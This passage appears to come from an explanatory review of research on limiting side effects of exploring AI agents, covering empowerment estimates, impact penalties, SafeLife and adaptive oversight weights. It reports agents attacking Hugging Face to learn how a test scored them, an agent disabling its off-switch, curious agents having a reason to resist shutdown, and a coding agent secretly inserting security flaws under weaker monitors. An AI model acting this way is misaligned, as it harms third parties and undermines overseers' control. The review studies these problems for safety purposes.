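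In simple text games where the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates tracked it closely. On three of four simulated websites, models with higher estimates also tended to earn more task reward. In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The empowerment estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative figure reflects approximation error.

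This could help people monitor agents, because a jump in the estimate might reveal that an agent has gained access to something important, even if nobody listed that kind of access in advance. But an agent that always deletes a customer database at a certain point would score zero for the deletion, like the robot that always moves north.

A high empowerment estimate can also reflect control unrelated to the task. One model left the simulated Reddit for real external websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models made up invalid commands that produced varied error messages, and the method counted this variety as control. On a fourth website, an online shop, higher empowerment was not associated with higher reward, perhaps because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices.

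### Exploration beyond the task

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models and found that curiosity beyond the assigned scope was generally weaker than other unwanted motives, such as self-preservation and flattery. They used two tests of curiosity. One counted how often a model chose to explore something unknown even when doing so reduced safety. The other counted how often a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Asking for clarification is a form of exploration that includes people, and a low score on this test is not reassuring because a model that doesn't ask has to guess what the user wants.

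Agents can also intrude on others to get information without being curious in any of these senses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test scored them. They sought this information to get a passing score, so the attack is not evidence of a curiosity reward. The delivery robot that woke a resident to ask about a shortcut also sought information for the sake of another goal, and removing an exploration bonus would not have stopped it.

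## Limiting the side effects of exploration

Designers who need an agent to explore cannot drop its exploration bonus, so they have to limit the damage another way. The main proposal is an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. Such penalties have worked well in small simulated worlds. They are harder to use with a curious agent, which has to explore before it can predict what its actions will change.

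### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues found that once an RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept going back to dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that the agent keeps earning a bonus in these situations because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience. In one recorded episode, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

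The team had also let the intrinsic reward continue after "game over" so that the agent would not become too cautious to attempt difficult manoeuvres. Dying therefore only delayed further novelty by the time it took the agent to play back to the same point.

Burda and colleagues report no measurements of this habit, which endangered the agent itself. Near misses with people would also be rare in a robot's experience, so the same bonus might reward them, but the games cannot test that.

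### Measuring damage in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) directly measured damage to an agent's surroundings. Its 26-by-26 grid follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent moves around the grid, adding and removing live cells. It earns points for building patterns on marked squares or clearing red cells, then leaves through an exit. Green patterns don't affect its score, so the agent can destroy them without penalty, like the vase.

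To score the damage, the program runs the grid for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, runs an untouched copy for the same number of steps, and averages the contents of each cell in each grid over those steps. It then calculates how much rearranging would turn one average into the other. Destroying a pattern counts in full, but shifting it slightly adds little to the score. A score of 0 means no damage to the green patterns, and 1 is roughly the most damage the agent could do.

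Agents trained only on the task scored 0.35 when building patterns, 0.27 when clearing cells and 0.62 when they only had to reach the exit. Early in training, damage fell by 30% to 50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, they got better at the task but did not cause less damage.

These agents had no curiosity bonus, and neither study compares side effects with and without one. Researchers could make that comparison by adding an RND bonus to a SafeLife agent and scoring the green patterns again.

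### Choosing a baseline

An impact penalty subtracts a charge from the agent's reward:

r − λ · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, d measures the deviation between them, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that a poor choice of either s′ or d can create new kinds of bad behaviour.

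The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the agent's starting state, but it can give the agent a reason to block changes that others make, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In one of their test grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the world permanently, so an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

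The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi either way, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase is broken, so rescuing it counts as a side effect. The agent can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is known as offsetting.

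The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. But some effects take time. A vase the agent has just placed on the belt, for example, has not broken yet. The program therefore simulates what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more, and compares the two futures.

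### Measuring the deviation

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. In its stepwise form,

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(V_y(s′) − V_y(s), 0)

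V_y(s) = (1 − γ) · [R(s₀; y) + γR(s₁; y) + γ²R(s₂; y) + …]

The sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. The sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … starts at s and continues as it would if the agent did nothing. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can reach y from x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot can stand in either of two places in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken, so there are four possible states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is whole, but only two after it breaks, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If there are several vases, breaking the first raises d by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. So d is higher when more vases are broken, but each break adds half as much as the one before. If an accident has already destroyed three vases, breaking a fourth adds only about 0.06.

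Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Its penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's total reward is

r − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from taking action a and then pursuing goal i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose the two other goals are to put flowers in the vase and to reach the window. If the robot does nothing, it could expect a reward of 0.9 from the first goal and 0.6 from the second. Breaking the vase cuts the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The penalty is 0.9 and the divisor is 1.5, so the robot's reward falls by 0.6λ. Because the divisor shrinks as the agent loses options, breaking a fourth vase can reduce the reward as much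 as breaking the first.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent would be switched off by default, preventing the shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, so the penalty is large. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. This matters for curious agents, which have a reason to avoid shutdown because they would find nothing new afterward.

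### What one broken vase is worth

Suppose breaking the vase gives the robot a novelty bonus of 1, nothing else in the room is new, and d = 0.5 as before. If the robot sees the shards only once, it breaks the vase whenever λ is below 2.

If the robot can stay and look at the broken pieces, the bonus for the Nth look is 1/√N. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses from looking forever add up to about 16.4. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized 0.5λ once, so the weight λ must exceed about 33 to protect the vase. Under the inaction baseline, it is penalized 0.5λ at every step for as long as the vase is broken, which adds up to 50λ after discounting, so any weight above about 0.33 is enough. A weight of 1 would therefore protect the vase only under the inaction baseline.

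A large weight also interferes with the task. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a box but has to break a seal on it, an irreversible change with a deviation of 0.1. Under the stepwise baseline, the delivery is worthwhile only if λ is below 10, so no single weight both allows the delivery and protects the vase. If the designers cut the novelty bonus to a tenth of its size, the vase is safe when λ is above 3.3, and any λ between 3.3 and 10 works. The designers therefore have to choose λ and the weight on the novelty bonus together.

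### Early results

The first tests used grids small enough for the program to list every state. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and AUP both made the agent interfere with the sushi under the starting-state baseline, but not under the inaction or stepwise baselines. Most versions of the penalty led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt under the inaction baseline, but none did under the stepwise baseline. In a third grid, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could either leave it movable or wedge it in a corner. The agent kept the box out of the corner when the penalty used relative reachability or AUP, but the simple reachability measure failed under every baseline.

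Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grids. An agent without a penalty wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. AUP avoided all three, as well as offsetting and interference. Its penalty used random goals, so nobody had told it what counted as damage, and in one test as few as five such goals were enough. But the AUP agent planned with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model still disabled the off-switch unless the penalty weight λ was above 1, and at those weights it never reached its goal in the other grids.

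In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley tried only a crude penalty, which charged λ for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | λ | Task performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Clearing cells | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Reaching the exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 |
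| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty reduced damage but also lowered performance somewhat. On the third, it ruined performance without reducing damage. The penalty also caused interference. When the researchers added yellow patterns that kept growing at random to the clearing task, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised damage to these patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the grid in its starting state.

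### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward for what it could still do. In a world without chance, this is

(w/|S|) Σ min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

where w is a weight and the sum runs over every state that a later task might require. The agent could reach that state in n steps from where it is now, or in m steps from where it would be if it had done nothing. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, m is infinite and the term is zero, so the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. The paper proves that the extra reward gives no incentive to interfere in worlds without chance.

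The tests compared the future-task agent with one rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, the future-task agent caused no side effects, while the second agent caused two per episode, as many as an agent with no extra reward. Collecting a coin was irreversible, so the second agent lost its reward for reversibility whatever it did with the boxes. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A future-task agent using a neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the agent rewarded for reversibility.

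The paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to close the door. An inaction baseline that runs from the start does give the robot a reason to close it. Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting.

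### Problems still open in 2021

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that no existing baseline separates desirable from undesirable offsetting. They also noted that doing nothing is not always safe. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its driving program stops acting, so a penalty that uses the crash as its baseline will discourage very little.

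In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes a great deal, so a large penalty on change stops the agent from moving, while a small one barely restrains it. These penalties also measure how large a change is, not whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases, and so might choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits more oxygen.

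Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. The range of good values can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to causing harm.

These measures also leave out what other people can still do, a gap that joint empowerment tries to fill. They do not penalize a robot for reading private letters and putting them back.

### A weight that adjusts itself

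Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, let the weight change while the agent is working. They also replaced AUP's estimates of future reward with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be language models or any other program that rates an action. The agent picks the action with the highest

U(s, a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

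where U is the agent's own rating, qᵢ is the rating by overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, the program records a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of violations that the designers will accept, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless steps cancel out one violation. The rule allows λ to fall below zero after a long run of harmless steps, and the agent would then gain by choosing actions that the overseers rate differently from the default. In a test with coding agents, Overman and Bayati prevented this by keeping λ at or above zero.

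They prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 1, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

As with a cap on expected cost, the guarantee applies only to the average, so a 5% target allows about 500 violations in 10,000 steps. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The proof also assumes that the default action is harmless, that the overseers rate every other action at least slightly differently from it, and that the program observes each loss. The last two assumptions could fail in the case of the private letters. If the overseers rate opening a drawer the same as waiting, no weight will prevent the program from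 opening it. And if the owner never finds out, the program records no loss and relaxes the penalty.

One set of experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures with labels for unethical choices. One language model rated the options for usefulness, and five weaker ones rated them for qualities such as honesty and fairness. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an unrestrained agent committed avoidable violations on 21.5% of its steps. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, respectively. The agent lost no reward under the 15% target, but the 5% target cut its average score from 54.0 to 39.5. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and the score from 435 to 332. The default action was the option with the fewest violations, so the program needed a violation count for every option before the agent chose, and a robot in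 an unfamiliar building would not have those counts.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by animals, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. When both methods harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable weight earned more reward (70 compared with 62), and the share of steps with harm varied much less between runs. But the loss treated a step that harmed one animal the same as a step that harmed several, just as the simple reachability measure does not distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. In a pair of 70-step walks, one in summer and one in winter, the agent with the adjustable weight harmed 116 animals in total, and the agent with the fixed weight harmed 107.

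In a third experiment, weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to insert security flaws. The rate of flawed code stayed close to the target.

### Learning what breaks

To penalize an action for its consequences, an agent has to predict them. In the early tests, the predictions came from a perfect model or from the agent's own experience. Krakovna and colleagues supplied a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the agent learned from its own movements which states it could reach. Turner and colleagues' agents learned their estimates over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. The published results cover only the trained agents and omit the side effects they caused during training, such as crates getting stuck in corners.

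Choosing the penalty's weight takes more trials. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, trained the agent for 10,000 episodes with each one, and kept the weight that scored best on a measure that counted side effects. Finding a weight that protects the vase therefore required testing weights that failed to protect it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* treats damage during learning as a problem separate from side effects, and Lindner and colleagues also set it aside. An exploration bonus makes the two problems harder to separate, and the bonus is largest when the estimate of impact is least accurate.

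Krakovna and colleagues' agent shows why side effects are hard to limit during exploration. It starts by assuming that no state leads to any other, and adds connections as it experiences them. When a robot that learns this way first walks through a door, it has no record of a way back, so it treats everything on the side it left as unreachable. When it first breaks a vase, it likewise treats every state with the vase intact as unreachable. It can't distinguish the two events until it tries to return, and in both cases it is penalized only after it acts.

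At first, therefore, the penalty applies to whatever is unfamiliar, which is also what the bonus rewards. If the penalty were weighted heavily enough to stop the robot from breaking its first vase, it would also stop the robot from opening its first door.

A robot could instead start with a rough estimate. Suppose one unfamiliar object in a hundred is fragile, breaking one counts as a deviation of 0.5, and λ is 40. The expected penalty for handling an unfamiliar object is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.2. If handling something new earns a bonus of 1, the robot will handle every unfamiliar object it finds, with a 63% chance of breaking at least one in the first hundred. λ would have to exceed 200 to stop this, and the robot would then handle no unfamiliar objects.

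Prior knowledge can help an agent avoid some harms without first causing them. A language model trained on text about vases can predict that one will shatter on a tiled floor, so overseers like Overman and Bayati's can object before a robot has dropped anything. This should work best for harms that people have often written about. It will help less with the local facts a robot explores a building to learn, such as which resident wakes easily or which drawer holds the letters.

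### Simulators, resets, questions and feedback

Lindner and colleagues recommend testing a penalty in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, including some with extreme conditions. The agent can then make its early mistakes in simulation, where they do no real damage. But a curious robot that moves from a simulator to a real building will make its largest prediction errors where the simulator was wrong. A surprise bonus would then draw it towards the things whose consequences it predicts worst. Designers could avoid this by switching off the bonus after the simulation, provided the robot has nothing more to learn on site.

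Resetting the environment can put a room back as it was, but it can't make up for the sleep a resident has lost. Some methods train the agent to restore the starting state itself, but the agent still has to learn which of its actions it can undo.

Asking people is the only one of these approaches that can prevent the first irreversible act in the real building. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty should prompt the agent to consult the designer instead of reducing its reward. This would suit an agent that confuses doors with vases, because a person can tell it which is which. Like handing exploration to a mentor, it takes people's time, and the robot would ask most often at the beginning. The designer may also be the wrong person to ask, since permission to open a drawer of letters should come from whoever owns the letters.

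Learning from feedback takes less planning. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that learns a separate reward for avoiding side effects and pursues it as far as it can without doing much worse at its task. Feedback after the agent breaks one vase can keep it from breaking another. Unlike a cap on known harms, feedback can also cover harms that nobody listed in advance, but someone has to notice and report them. Feedback is therefore most useful for harms that are frequent, visible and small, such as blocking a corridor, and least useful for hidden or permanent ones.

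### Deciding which risks are acceptable

None of these methods removes the risk entirely. *Acceptable Misalignment*, a position paper by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (October 2026), argues that designers should therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. The paper discusses robots capable of open-ended learning, which are assigned to learn as much as possible and often follow rewards for novelty or surprise. Nobody can list in advance what such a robot will learn. The paper compares the problem to building a playground, where children will sometimes fall but a good designer makes sure they fall a short distance onto soft ground.

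They set three conditions. First, the risk must be limited, which depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Second, the risk must be justified, which depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it and whether they can obtain redress. Third, the assessment must stay open to revision as the robot and its surroundings change.

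The second condition adds a protection that the technical methods lack, since a 5% target for violations limits how often a robot wakes people but would allow it to wake the same resident every time. The first condition also rules out relying on an average alone, because van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable.

One proposal is to introduce robots in stages. Developers first test the robot and make sure its appearance does not suggest abilities it lacks. Experts then decide where it may work. Next it enters an organization such as a museum or hospital, where several overseers gradually widen the area it may work in and stop any behaviour that causes trouble. It may enter private homes only after these stages, and it may learn only within the range of behaviour approved in them.

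The paper contains no experiments and leaves open who would supervise the stages. Staging would make a robot's first irreversible mistake more likely to happen where someone is watching and can stop the robot, but it would not prevent the mistake. The patients and visitors in those places would face the early risk, so the second condition applies to them as well.

A curious robot would also have a growing incentive to leave the approved range, because as everything inside becomes familiar, the remaining novelty lies outside. The overseers would need to enforce the boundary with something like a locked door or a program that blocks the action, rather than with a penalty in the robot's reward, which the novelty bonus could outweigh.
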